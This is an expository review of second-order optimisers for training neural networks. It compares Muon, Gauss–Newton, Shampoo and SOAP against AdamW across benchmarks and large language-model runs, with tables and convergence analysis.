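Du and Su start from Newton's method and arrive at a rule close to Muon. They use K-FAC's model of one layer, in which the gradient is

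$$\Gamma = A\,(W - W^*)\,B,$$

where $W^*$ is a nearby minimum. The input factor $B$ is easy to measure, but the output curvature $A$ is not. Multiplying by $B^{-1}$ leaves $A(W - W^*)$. If all the singular values of $W - W^*$ are equal, it is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix $O$. Because $A$ is positive definite, orthogonalising $AO$ gives back $O$, so the method finds the direction of the Newton step without knowing $A$. The update is

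$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\operatorname{orth}(\Gamma B^{-1}),$$

where "orth" sets all nonzero singular values to one. If the inputs are also uncorrelated and equally large, $B$ is a multiple of the identity and the rule becomes Muon's.

Muon is therefore a Newton step for one layer under two assumptions, and both are doubtful. The first is that the inputs vary equally in all directions, but Du and Su found that in real networks they vary far more in some directions than in others. The second is that the singular values are equal, which must also hold for a Muon step to land on the minimum. Du and Su consider this plausible mainly at the start of training, when the error has no structure yet, and it cannot hold exactly if the matrix has more rows than columns.

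Their own case study shows how orthogonalisation affects the rate. A single linear layer fits exact targets with squared error, and the squared size of the inputs is $\kappa$ times larger in one direction than in the others. The table sets $\kappa = 100$ and uses the learning rates that minimise their worst-case bounds.

| Method | Factor per step | Steps per correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.990 | about 231 |
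| Gradient descent | 0.980 | about 115 |
| Newton–Muon | 0.586 | about 4 |
| Newton's method | 0 | one step reaches the minimum |

Correcting for the inputs removes the dependence on $\kappa$, but convergence is still linear. Without the orthogonalisation, the step $\Gamma B^{-1}$, suitably scaled, would be Newton's step and would solve the problem in one iteration. Muon does poorly here, so its insensitivity to conditioning in matrix factorisation does not extend to every problem.

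Newton–Muon reached Muon's final loss in 6 per cent fewer steps and about 4 per cent less time on a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. The gain is consistent with the finding that Shampoo's input-side factor helps more than its output-side factor, but it is far too small to suggest a different kind of convergence.

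## How much faster is a nearly exact Gauss–Newton step on a language model?

Shampoo, SOAP and Muon leave out most of the curvature to reduce the compute needed for each step. To measure how many extra steps this requires, Abreu and colleagues trained language models with nearly the whole Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, including the links between layers. They did not intend it as a practical optimiser. Kakade, in *Adam, Gauss–Newton, and What's Left on the Table for Second-Order Preconditioning*, calls full Gauss–Newton an "oracle" for judging methods that use less compute.

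The models follow the Llama design, with 45 million or 150 million parameters, and are trained on C4, a public collection of web text. The figures below are for the larger model.

### How one step works

Each step has four parts.

1. Replace the network by its linear approximation around the current parameters $\theta_k$.
2. Replace the cross-entropy of that linear network by its second-order Taylor expansion. For a displacement $d$ this gives

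$$L(\theta_k) + \nabla L(\theta_k)^\top d + \tfrac12\, d^\top G\, d,$$

whose minimum is the Gauss–Newton step $-G^{-1}\nabla L(\theta_k)$ when $G$ is invertible.

3. Minimise this quadratic approximately with Muon, using a new batch of about 131,000 tokens for each inner step.
4. Compute the true loss at 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 times the resulting displacement, and keep the best.

The program never forms $G$, because Muon needs only the gradient of the quadratic. The line search in the last part was essential for stable training.

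### Steps to a given loss

Abreu and colleagues first counted the steps each method needed to reach a loss of 3.25 nats on held-out text. Batch sizes differed between methods, but each was above that method's critical batch size, so a larger batch would hardly have reduced the count. The layerwise version of Gauss–Newton solves a separate quadratic for each layer.

| Method | Tokens per step | Steps to loss 3.25 | Total tokens |
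|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss–Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | about 35 billion |

Full Gauss–Newton needed 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP and about 16 times fewer than Muon.

A second experiment fixed the amount of data at 3 billion tokens and varied the batch size from 1.2 million to 120 million tokens. Gauss–Newton reached a lower loss than SOAP only with batches above about 4 million tokens. With batches of 120 million, it took only 20 steps and reached a loss of 3.45, while AdamW ended above 4.4. But AdamW reached 3.4 on the same amount of data with batches of 1.2 million. Gauss–Newton's results therefore worsened far less at very large batch sizes, but it did not use the data more efficiently than AdamW can at a suitable batch size.

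The third experiment measured how the number of steps needed to reach a loss of 3.4 depends on the batch size. With AdamW, the number stopped falling once batches reached about 4 million tokens. With SOAP and Muon, it fell with diminishing returns up to 12 million and changed little from there to 40 million. With Gauss–Newton, it was still falling at 40 million. This agrees with the noisy quadratic model, in which better preconditioning raises the critical batch size.

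### What the step count leaves out

Each of the 54 Gauss–Newton steps contains about 1,800 inner Muon steps, so the full run computes about 99,000 gradients in sequence, compared with 292 for SOAP. SOAP would finish much sooner if there were enough accelerators to process any batch at once. Gauss–Newton would save time in that situation only with an inner solver that needs far fewer sequential steps.

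The inner solver also limits how well the method can do. Ordinary Muon with the same small batches differs mainly in using the true network at every step, while the Gauss–Newton method keeps one linear approximation for 1,800 steps. Abreu and colleagues therefore treat small-batch Muon as an upper limit on their method's performance. On the same 13 billion tokens, Muon would take as many sequential steps, with less computation in each, and by their reasoning it should reach a loss at least as low.

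Seen this way, the experiment measures how rarely an optimiser needs to update its linear approximation of the network. Fifty-four updates are enough to reach a loss of 3.25. This is a surprising fact about a language model's loss, and it fits Meterez and colleagues' finding that a quadratic model built late in training stays accurate for a substantial part of the run.

All the runs started from a model that AdamW had trained on about 150 million tokens, 5 per cent of the usual budget. That is less data than one large Gauss–Newton step uses, but it covers the phase in which Meterez and colleagues saw the quadratic model fail almost immediately. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Gauss–Newton could train the model from random parameters.

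The machine time that Abreu and colleagues list suggests a larger slowdown than the factor of 1.5 given earlier. In the batch-size experiments, AdamW, Muon and SOAP took 6 to 20 hours on one H100 accelerator. Gauss–Newton took one to three days on four of them, or roughly 15 times as much accelerator time. The factor of 1.5 may refer to a more efficient version of the code that Abreu and colleagues also provide.

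### Which parts of the curvature matter?

The quadratic model approximates the network as linear and the cross-entropy as quadratic. The second approximation can be very inaccurate far from the point where the model is built. For example, with the two-class loss $\log(1+e^{-x})$, a quadratic model built at a margin of $x = 4$ predicts a loss of 0.73 at $x = -4$, but the true loss is 4.02.

To see whether this error matters, Abreu and colleagues tested a variant called GN-prox-linear, which keeps the exact cross-entropy and linearises only the network. The inner solver's problem remains convex. The variant reached nearly the same final losses as Gauss–Newton across batch sizes. It did not need the line search, probably because the exact cross-entropy already penalises steps that are too long. A second-order approximation of the cross-entropy is therefore good enough for the final loss, at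 least when a line search limits the steps.

The layerwise variant tests how much the links between layers matter, since K-FAC, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon all ignore them. It minimises one quadratic per layer while holding the other layers fixed, then applies all the changes together. Each layer's change is computed to correct the same error, so the combined change overshoots, as in the two-weight example of the previous section. If twelve layers each corrected the whole error, the right fraction of the combined step would be 1/12, or about 0.08. Abreu and colleagues did have to allow steps as short as 0.04 in the line search.

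With that change, the layerwise version needed only 1.4 times as many steps as the full method, on half the batch. With 3 billion tokens of data, it also did about as well as the full method for batches of up to 40 million tokens. SOAP needed 3.7 times as many steps as the layerwise version. Most of the gap between SOAP and full Gauss–Newton therefore comes from how SOAP approximates the curvature within each layer. A better approximation could close much of that gap without information about the links between layers.

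### Does the loss curve show a quadratic rate?

The published loss curve falls steeply and then flattens. After ten Gauss–Newton steps, the loss was below 3.75, while the other methods had made little progress. The remaining 44 steps brought it to 3.25. Quadratic convergence shows the opposite pattern, because each step adds more correct digits than the one before.

By a rough calculation, the curve is far from quadratic convergence. Suppose the lowest loss this model could reach is 3.2. Over those 44 steps, the gap above it shrank from at most 0.55 to 0.05, or by about 5 per cent per step on average. If each step had squared the gap, it would have gone from 0.55 to 0.30, 0.09 and 0.008, passing the target at the third step. If the lowest loss is instead 3.0, the average reduction is only 2.5 per cent per step.

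The gain over SOAP is best read as a large constant factor, which would stay the same at lower target losses. If the method converged quadratically, its advantage over a linearly convergent method would grow without limit as the target loss was lowered. Abreu and colleagues give exact step counts for only one target loss, so their results cannot directly distinguish the two cases.

The experiment could hardly have revealed a quadratic rate in any case:

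- Training stops at a chosen loss, far from any minimum.
- Each step uses a new sample of text, so gradient noise sets a floor.
- Muon solves each quadratic only approximately, and the solutions don't become more accurate as training goes on. Results depended on the choice of inner optimiser and improved when each solve started from the previous one, so the solves were probably far from exact.
- A model with 150 million parameters can't match the true probability of every next token. The part of the Hessian that $G$ omits therefore need not vanish at the minimum, and this would leave a linear term in the error even if every solve were exact.

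### Why dropping part of the Hessian can help

Abreu and colleagues used $G$ instead of the Hessian because Newton's method is unreliable where the curvature is negative. *Error whitening* (McKay, Wetton and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to prefer $G$, based on how the network's outputs change during training in the limit of very short steps. Under gradient descent, the kernel matrix $JJ^\top$, where $J$ is the matrix of output derivatives, makes some errors shrink much faster than others, as in the theory of wide networks. The Gauss–Newton step cancels $JJ^\top$ if the rows of $J$ are linearly independent. Newton's method also includes the curvature of the network, which spoils the cancellation.

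The two-weight loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ shows the difference. The table gives the residual $ab - 1$ for both methods, starting from $a = b = 2$. Both methods stay on the line $a = b$. The Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every point they visit before the minimum, but its eigenvector is perpendicular to the line. The gradient has no component in that direction, so the negative curvature doesn't affect the Newton steps.

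| Step | Gauss–Newton | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.00061 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.00000009 | 0.0018 |

At the start, the curvature along the step is 8 in the Gauss–Newton matrix and 11 in the Hessian. The extra 3 comes from the network's curvature multiplied by the large residual, and it makes the Newton step too short. This extra term shrinks with the residual, and both methods eventually converge quadratically. In this example, Gauss–Newton gains its advantage before quadratic convergence begins. But on the large-residual problem in the first section, Gauss–Newton moves away from the minimum.

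McKay and colleagues tested the idea by training a network with about 13,000 parameters to fit a smooth function of two variables. The losses were the fourth power of the residual and log-cosh, which is close to squared error for small residuals. They also tested a Jacobian-only method, which uses $J^\top J$ whatever the loss. The table shows the final mean squared errors.

| Method | Quartic loss | Log-cosh loss |
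|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton | $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Jacobian-only | $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Newton | $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Muon | $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Adam | $9.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The three curvature methods took 7,001 steps each, while Adam and Muon took 200,001. On a physics-informed network for the Allen–Cahn equation, a standard test problem, Gauss–Newton reached a relative error of 0.01 per cent. Adam reached 40 per cent, and Newton's method stayed at 99 per cent even with twice as many steps as Gauss–Newton.

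Newton's method may have done poorly partly because of how McKay and colleagues ran it. They approximated each curvature matrix by its largest eigenvalues and set the negative ones to zero, so their version makes no progress along directions of negative curvature. But they also found direct evidence that the network's curvature matters. On the path that Newton's method took with the quartic loss, the changes in the outputs under Newton and Gauss–Newton steps had a cosine similarity of only 0.24 at a loss of 0.01. At a loss of 0.00001, the similarity was still only 0.65, compared with 0.90 on Muon's path. Newton's method seems to move towards parameters where the network's curvature stays large.

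None of these results implies a quadratic rate, and a theory of infinitesimal steps cannot be used to show one. With the quartic loss, even full steps would converge only linearly, because a Gauss–Newton step on an exactly linear network removes one third of each residual, as Newton's method does on $x^4$.

The ranking was quite different with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. On the MNIST digits, the Jacobian-only method classified 98.1 per cent of the test images correctly, Adam 97.7, Muon 97.4, Newton 92.4 and Gauss–Newton only 84.9. Gauss–Newton reached about 90 per cent within ten steps, then got worse. McKay and colleagues trace this to the curvature of the loss, which almost vanishes once the network is confident. With two classes and a predicted probability $p$, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, and dividing by such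 small numbers magnifies every error.

Abreu and colleagues trained language models with the same matrix and the same loss, and the models did not collapse. Their inner solver, Muon, probably prevented collapse. It takes a limited number of steps of set length, so it cannot move as far along nearly flat directions as an exact inverse would, and the line search shortens the resulting step further.

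### Exact Gauss–Newton with small batches

An earlier study, *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* (Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues, 2024), reached a much less favourable conclusion about Gauss–Newton. It used reversible networks, in which one can compute each layer's input from its output, and this makes an exact step practical. The method divides the desired change in the outputs equally among the layers, traces each share back through the inverse of the later layers, and solves a small linear problem for each layer's weights. The step takes about as much computation as a gradient unless the batch is much larger than the layer width. The largest network had 147 million parameters, nearly the same as the larger language model.

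On a fixed set of 1,024 images, all used in every batch, Gauss–Newton was much faster than Adam and stochastic gradient descent. With the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets and mini-batches of 1,024 images, Gauss–Newton improved quickly and then stalled, and Adam reached lower losses on both training and test images. On CIFAR-10, even stochastic gradient descent eventually overtook Gauss–Newton. Since the training loss stalled too, the "poor generalization" in the paper's title includes a failure of improvements on one mini-batch to carry over to the next.

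To find the cause, Buffelli and colleagues measured the loss on each mini-batch just before and after the step computed from it. Gauss–Newton reduced this loss far more than the other methods, and continued to do so until about the 80th pass through the data, long after overall progress had stopped, which showed that Gauss–Newton was overfitting each mini-batch in turn. Smaller learning rates, weight decay and the usual ways of regularising the inverse did not help.

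The size of the batch relative to the network explains much of the contrast with the language models. A mini-batch of 1,024 images with ten outputs each gives 10,240 numbers to fit, and a network with 147 million parameters can change all of them independently. An exact step is therefore calculated to correct every output in the batch, including the noise. In the experiment of Abreu and colleagues, one step covered 240 million tokens, each with an output for every word fragment in the vocabulary, which is too many for any step of a 150-million-parameter model to fit. Gauss–Newton also matched or beat SOAP on held-out loss, though a model that sees fresh text throughout training has little chance to memorise it.

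Buffelli and colleagues propose a second explanation, that Gauss–Newton trains the network in the lazy regime, where it behaves almost like its linear approximation at the start of training and learns no new features. The neural tangent kernel and the network's internal representations hardly changed under Gauss–Newton but changed considerably under Adam. However, they also hardly changed under stochastic gradient descent, which still overtook Gauss–Newton. So lazy training can't be the whole reason for the stall, though it may limit the final accuracy.

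The lack of damping is a more likely cause. Earlier work had found damping or truncation essential for successful training, and Buffelli and colleagues acknowledge that their layer-by-layer inverse is hard to combine with either. As written, their update also omits the curvature of the loss, which makes it a Jacobian-only method. McKay and colleagues used a Jacobian-only method on MNIST with even smaller batches of 512 images, and it beat Adam. They discarded the smallest eigenvalues and chose the length of each step by a line search. The networks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

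### Damping, and switching back to Adam

Recent theory supports the idea that damping matters for generalisation. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) studies a damped mini-batch method that adds up the curvature matrices from all past steps when training wide networks. The sum grows with the number of steps $k$, so the steps shrink roughly as $1/k$, which averages out the noise. The bound on the excess training loss also falls roughly as $1/k$, down to a level set by the network's width. This is slower than linear convergence, as one would expect with noisy gradients.

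Cayci also bounds the gap between training and test loss by analysing how much replacing a single training example would change the result. In a direction with very little curvature, one example can move the parameters a long way, so the bound is tighter when the smallest eigenvalue of the accumulated matrix is large. More damping tightens it further but slows the optimisation.

In *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) respond more directly to Buffelli and colleagues. They argue that Gauss–Newton methods speed up the lazy phase but then tend to stay close to it. They test this on grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. On a small transformer that learned modular arithmetic, validation accuracy rose sooner with Gauss–Newton but levelled off at 45 per cent, while Adam reached 100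 per cent. Further Gauss–Newton steps didn't improve accuracy, but switching to Adam raised it to 100 per cent.

They saw the same pattern on MNIST with artificially enlarged initial weights, which delay generalisation. After 2,000 damped Gauss–Newton steps, 20,000 AdamW steps raised test accuracy to the level reached with AdamW alone, or slightly above it. The reverse order seems to work less well. When Buffelli and colleagues trained with Adam first and then switched to Gauss–Newton, the loss stalled again, only slightly lower than before.

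These tasks are small, some of them were designed to delay generalisation, and the language-model runs of Abreu and colleagues made good progress with Gauss–Newton after an AdamW warm-up. Still, Jiang and colleagues point out that using a second-order method first and Adam last reverses the usual practice for differential equations. A quadratic rate could only appear close to a minimum, in the last phase of training, which they would leave to Adam.

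## How much do practical second-order optimisers save in large training runs?

The nearly exact Gauss–Newton method saved many steps but was slow to run. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon use less computation per step, and usually save between 10% and 50% of the tokens or time needed to train with AdamW. In the language-model benchmark with the most thorough tuning, the saving for the largest models was at the lower end of that range.

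Researchers measure savings in steps, tokens or hours, and the results can differ. A larger batch can save steps without saving tokens, and an optimiser that uses fewer tokens may save no time if each step is slower. Many papers report a speed-up, which is the amount of training AdamW needs to reach a result divided by the amount the other optimiser needs. A speed-up of 2 saves 50 per cent of the training, 1.4 saves 29 per cent and 1.1 saves 9 per cent.

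### Hours to a target

The AlgoPerf benchmark measures how long a training algorithm takes to bring a network to a fixed score on held-out data, using the same hardware for every entry. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results of its first competition, which drew 18 entries from ten teams. Entrants could change the training algorithm but not the network. In the main track, each entry came with one range of settings for all eight tasks. The organisers tried five settings from that range on each task, kept the fastest, repeated this five times and took the median. Scoring all the entries took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight V100 accelerators each.

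The winning entry, a distributed version of Shampoo, trained about 28 per cent faster on average than the baseline, NAdamW, which is AdamW with a look-ahead form of momentum. The table gives training times as a fraction of the time limit.

| Task | NAdamW baseline | Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
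| Classifying images, ResNet | missed | missed | missed |
| Classifying images, transformer | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Recognising speech, Conformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Recognising speech, DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Shampoo's saving over the baseline ranged from 5 per cent on one speech task to 57 per cent on a molecular task. The average counts the ResNet task as a tie because neither method reliably reached the target in time.

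The last column shows the runner-up, Schedule-Free AdamW, which was only about 2 per cent slower than Shampoo on average and took less than half as long on translation. It uses no matrix preconditioner, and it averages the parameters during training instead of lowering the learning rate on a preset schedule. Using curvature was therefore not the only way to get most of the gain.

### How far tuning moves the result

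*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a later round of AlgoPerf, which tested how well each method works without tuning for the task. The round compared 13 entries on nine tasks, now including a language model. Each entry had to use the same settings on every task, apart from the batch size. Schedule-Free AdamW came first and Muon sixth, behind five entries that were all forms of AdamW. No one entered Shampoo or SOAP.

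Muon often narrowly missed the targets and received no credit for those it missed. When the organisers made every target 12 per cent easier, Muon moved to first place.

They also tried 100 settings for each of several optimisers. The scores below are the time limit divided by the time taken to reach the target, averaged over the nine tasks, so higher is better. Some of the times are extrapolated from runs that stopped before reaching the target.

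| Optimiser | One setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Muon's score is 31 per cent higher than NAdamW's with separate tuning for each task, but 6 per cent lower with one setting for all tasks. Whether Muon counts as faster here therefore depends on how much tuning the user can do.

A poorly tuned baseline can also make a new optimiser look faster than it is. Many optimiser papers had reused the AdamW settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 for small models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. Papers on several new optimisers had claimed a twofold speed-up over baselines of this kind.

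The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT efficiently, now has a track for optimisers. According to Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran coding agents on it, the track fixes the data and the 124-million-parameter model. Entrants change only the optimiser and related settings, and try to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible. Computing time doesn't count, which favours methods whose steps take longer to compute.

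According to secondary accounts of a dispute on the speedrun in June 2026, Shampoo first placed between Adam and Muon, then became competitive after a numerical fix and new settings. In the same accounts, Muon's own count also dropped, from 3,325 steps to 3,250. That change is only about 2 per cent, but it is enough to reorder close entries.

### Tokens saved on small language models

Wen and colleagues designed their benchmark to rule out weak baselines. They trained Llama-style models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters on a public mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They used one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. For each of eleven optimisers, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They ran this full search for six combinations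 of model size and data amount. For six more, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted.

To express the results as speed-ups, they fitted AdamW's loss at each model size as

$$\hat L(D) = \alpha D^{-b} + \beta,$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $\alpha$, $b$ and $\beta$ are constants. They then solved for the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach another optimiser's final loss.

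No optimiser had a speed-up above 1.4. Muon, SOAP and Kron, another optimiser that multiplies gradients by matrices, reached about 1.3 on models of up to 520 million parameters. Methods that scale each parameter separately stayed below 1.2 on average. Sophia, whose original paper claimed a speed-up of 2, gave no significant gain on models below 500 million parameters. Muon had the largest speed-up with less data, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla amount of data.

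A second large benchmark produced a different ranking. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) covers about 2,900 training runs on models with up to 720 million parameters, which took roughly 30,000 GPU hours. The researchers tuned each method near the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data and mostly kept those settings for longer runs. On the largest models, trained on up to 48 billion tokens, AdEMAMix and MARS reached the lowest losses. MARS is a version of AdamW that corrects for gradient noise. Neither uses a matrix preconditioner.

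Wen and colleagues offer two explanations, batch size and learning rate. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues never went below 400,000. Small batches favour methods that average out noise over methods that precondition. Small batches can't explain the 720-million-parameter results, where each batch held a million tokens, so Wen and colleagues point to learning rates there. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, but Wen and colleagues generally found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best at a similar model size. They also tuned Muon's learning rate for the embeddings separately.

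AlgoPerf offers some independent support for AdEMAMix on text. AdEMAMix reached the target on the language-modelling task in 27 per cent of the time limit, compared with 38 per cent for the baseline, though it did poorly on most other tasks. The ranking of the best optimisers for language models is therefore still unsettled, even after thousands of runs. A fair comparison would require at least retuning every method at each batch size.

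### Does the advantage shrink as models grow?

The most important result from Wen and colleagues for large-scale training is that the speed-up falls with model size.

| Parameters | Speed-up over AdamW | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | up to 1.4 | 29 per cent |
| 300 and 520 million | about 1.3 | 23 per cent |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 | 9 per cent |
| 7 billion, predicted for Muon | slightly below 1 | none |

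At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP were no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, so their matrix preconditioning sped up training about as much as NAdamW's small change to AdamW's momentum. After training on 193 billion tokens, the Muon model averaged 67.0 per cent on ten standard benchmarks and the AdamW model averaged 67.2 per cent.

The evidence for the decline is weaker in the lower rows of the table. Wen and colleagues tuned the three smaller sizes directly but extrapolated the settings for the largest, and they checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. If the extrapolated settings suited Muon less well than AdamW, the comparison would understate Muon's gain. The 7-billion-parameter figure comes from curves fitted to 16 runs on models at most a sixth of that size, and it applies only to the Chinchilla amount of data.

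They also describe the speed-up as "inversely proportional" to model size, which doesn't match their own numbers. If it were, a model with nine times as many parameters would have a ninth of the speed-up, about 0.15 instead of the reported 1.1. The results show that the speed-up declines as models get larger, but they don't establish a formula for the decline.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had reported a much larger saving earlier in 2025, in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). The company trained five pairs of models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on 9 to 39 billion tokens. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52 per cent of the compute.

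They searched a grid of settings for AdamW and reused the best ones for Muon, which should favour AdamW if it favours either. However, their AdamW learning rates were all below 0.001, several times lower than the best values Wen and colleagues found on models of similar size. The models, data and schedules differed, so this doesn't prove the AdamW baseline was weak, but the low learning rates could account for part of the gap between a speed-up of 1.9 and one of 1.1 to 1.4.

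### Training on trillions of tokens

Muon needed two changes before Moonshot could use it on a large model, the first of which was weight decay. In a test on an 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Muon without weight decay started faster than AdamW, but some weights kept growing and the advantage faded. Muon with weight decay finished ahead of AdamW and the version without it.

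The second change corrected the size of the updates. An orthogonal update to an $A \times B$ matrix has $\min(A,B)$ singular values equal to one, so the squares of its entries add up to $\min(A,B)$. Spread over $AB$ entries, this gives a typical entry of size

$$\sqrt{\frac{\min(A,B)}{AB}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(A,B)}}.$$

Muon's update for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has entries of about 1/64 in size, and those for a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix are half that. Liu and colleagues multiply the update for an $A$ by $B$ matrix by $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, which makes the typical entry 0.2 before the learning rate is applied. AdamW's updates usually have entries of 0.2 to 0.4, so Muon can use AdamW's learning rate and weight decay.

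With these changes, they trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The full run used 5.7 trillion tokens. They also trained a copy of the model with AdamW to 1.2 trillion tokens and compared the two models at that point.

| Benchmark | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, MMLU | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning, BBH | 45.3 | 43.2 |
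| Programming, HumanEval | 29.3 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics, MATH | 16.1 | 19.8 |

Muon was well ahead in programming and mathematics but behind in reasoning. The comparison comes from the middle of a run, before the learning rate had fallen to its minimum. Wen and colleagues warn against comparing optimisers at this stage because their ranking can reverse as the learning rate falls.

In a study of larger models, Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model and mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, with a standard batch of 25 million tokens. Like Moonshot, they matched the size of the updates instead of tuning each optimiser separately. SOAP and Muon consistently reached lower losses than AdamW, and the KL version of SOAP was slightly ahead of Muon.

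Khona and colleagues don't convert these gaps into tokens saved, but their larger-batch runs show how many steps Muon can save. On the 30-billion-parameter model, they tripled Muon's batch to 75 million tokens, which cuts training on 3 trillion tokens from roughly 120,000 steps to 40,000. Compared with AdamW at the standard batch size, Muon averaged 0.3 points lower in programming, 1.8 higher in mathematics and 0.7 higher in commonsense reasoning. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon at twice the batch size had no loss spikes and reached a lower final loss than AdamW. It scored 4.5 points higher in programming but 3.3 points lower in mathematics.

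AdamW did not benefit from larger batches in these experiments, but Khona and colleagues left its averaging constants and damping constant $\varepsilon$ at their usual values. Semenov and colleagues found that AdamW performed better in long runs when it averaged squared gradients over more steps, so a retuned AdamW might also have performed better with large batches.

Both matrix optimisers, SOAP and Muon, needed changes at this scale. Khona and colleagues refreshed SOAP's eigenvectors at every step and used its KL version to remove the remaining loss spikes on a 30-billion-parameter model. They also tried Muon on models that combine attention with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text. Orthogonalising the updates to the small filters in the Mamba layers reduced accuracy and sometimes produced invalid numbers, so they trained those filters with AdamW.

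These results seem to contradict the prediction that Muon's advantage disappears at 7 billion parameters. Batch size may explain much of the difference. NVIDIA's standard batch has 25 million tokens, about 50 times as many as the batch in Wen and colleagues' best AdamW run on their smallest model. Better preconditioning raises the critical batch size, so Muon and SOAP should have a larger advantage in NVIDIA's runs. The 1.1-fold speed-up measures how much less data a model needs at a well-chosen batch size, while the threefold cut in steps measures how far engineers can spread a run over more machines before quality suffers.

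### Which released models use these methods?

Moonshot trained its openly released model Moonlight with Muon, according to the model's technical report. It also used Muon for Moonlight's much larger successor, Kimi K2. Wen and colleagues, citing the Kimi K2 report, identify that optimiser as MuonClip, a variant of Muon. NVIDIA lists both Kimi K2 and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as trained with Muon.

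These examples all involve Muon, which stores less than AdamW, whereas SOAP stores considerably more. They are all open-weight models, so they provide little evidence about what the developers of the strongest closed models use. AdamW remains the usual choice. In 2025, Wen and colleagues described Kimi K2 as a notable exception among large models, and in 2026 Ranganath still called AdamW the reference optimiser for most language-model training.

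Switching optimisers matters less after pretraining. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's public model Qwen2.5-7B with both optimisers. Muon did slightly worse on three benchmarks and scored 85.8 on grade-school mathematics, compared with 89.8 for the other optimiser. Muon worked best for fine-tuning when the model had also been pretrained with it.

### A constant factor, not a faster rate

An optimiser with a constant speed-up $s$ needs $D$ tokens to reach the loss that AdamW reaches after $sD$ tokens. Its loss curve is AdamW's curve shifted sideways when both are plotted against the logarithm of $D$. A faster convergence rate would make the curve steeper, and the speed-up would grow during training.

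The curves that Liu and colleagues fitted to their final losses are

$$L_{\text{Muon}} = 2.506\,C^{-0.052}, \qquad L_{\text{AdamW}} = 2.608\,C^{-0.054},$$

where $C$ is the compute used for training. The exponents are almost equal, and Muon's is slightly the smaller. To lower the loss by a tenth, AdamW needs about 7.0 times as much compute and Muon about 7.6 times. Taken literally, the curves imply that Muon's speed-up falls by about 8 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute, although a difference this small could be an error in the fit. Each point on the curves is a separate run with a larger model and more data, so they don't measure the convergence of any single run. They do show that Muon hasn't changed how expensive it is to keep improving a model.

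Wen and colleagues, however, found that at a fixed model size the speed-ups of Muon, SOAP and Kron grew with the amount of data, as they would if the curve were steeper. The effect is modest. If the speed-up rose from 1.3 to 1.4 as the data increased eightfold, the exponent $b$ in the fitted law would be only about 4 per cent larger. A slightly lower floor $\beta$ would also make the speed-up grow, even if the exponent stayed the same. In either case, the gap to the floor would still shrink as a power of the number of tokens, which is slower than linear convergence and far slower than quadratic.

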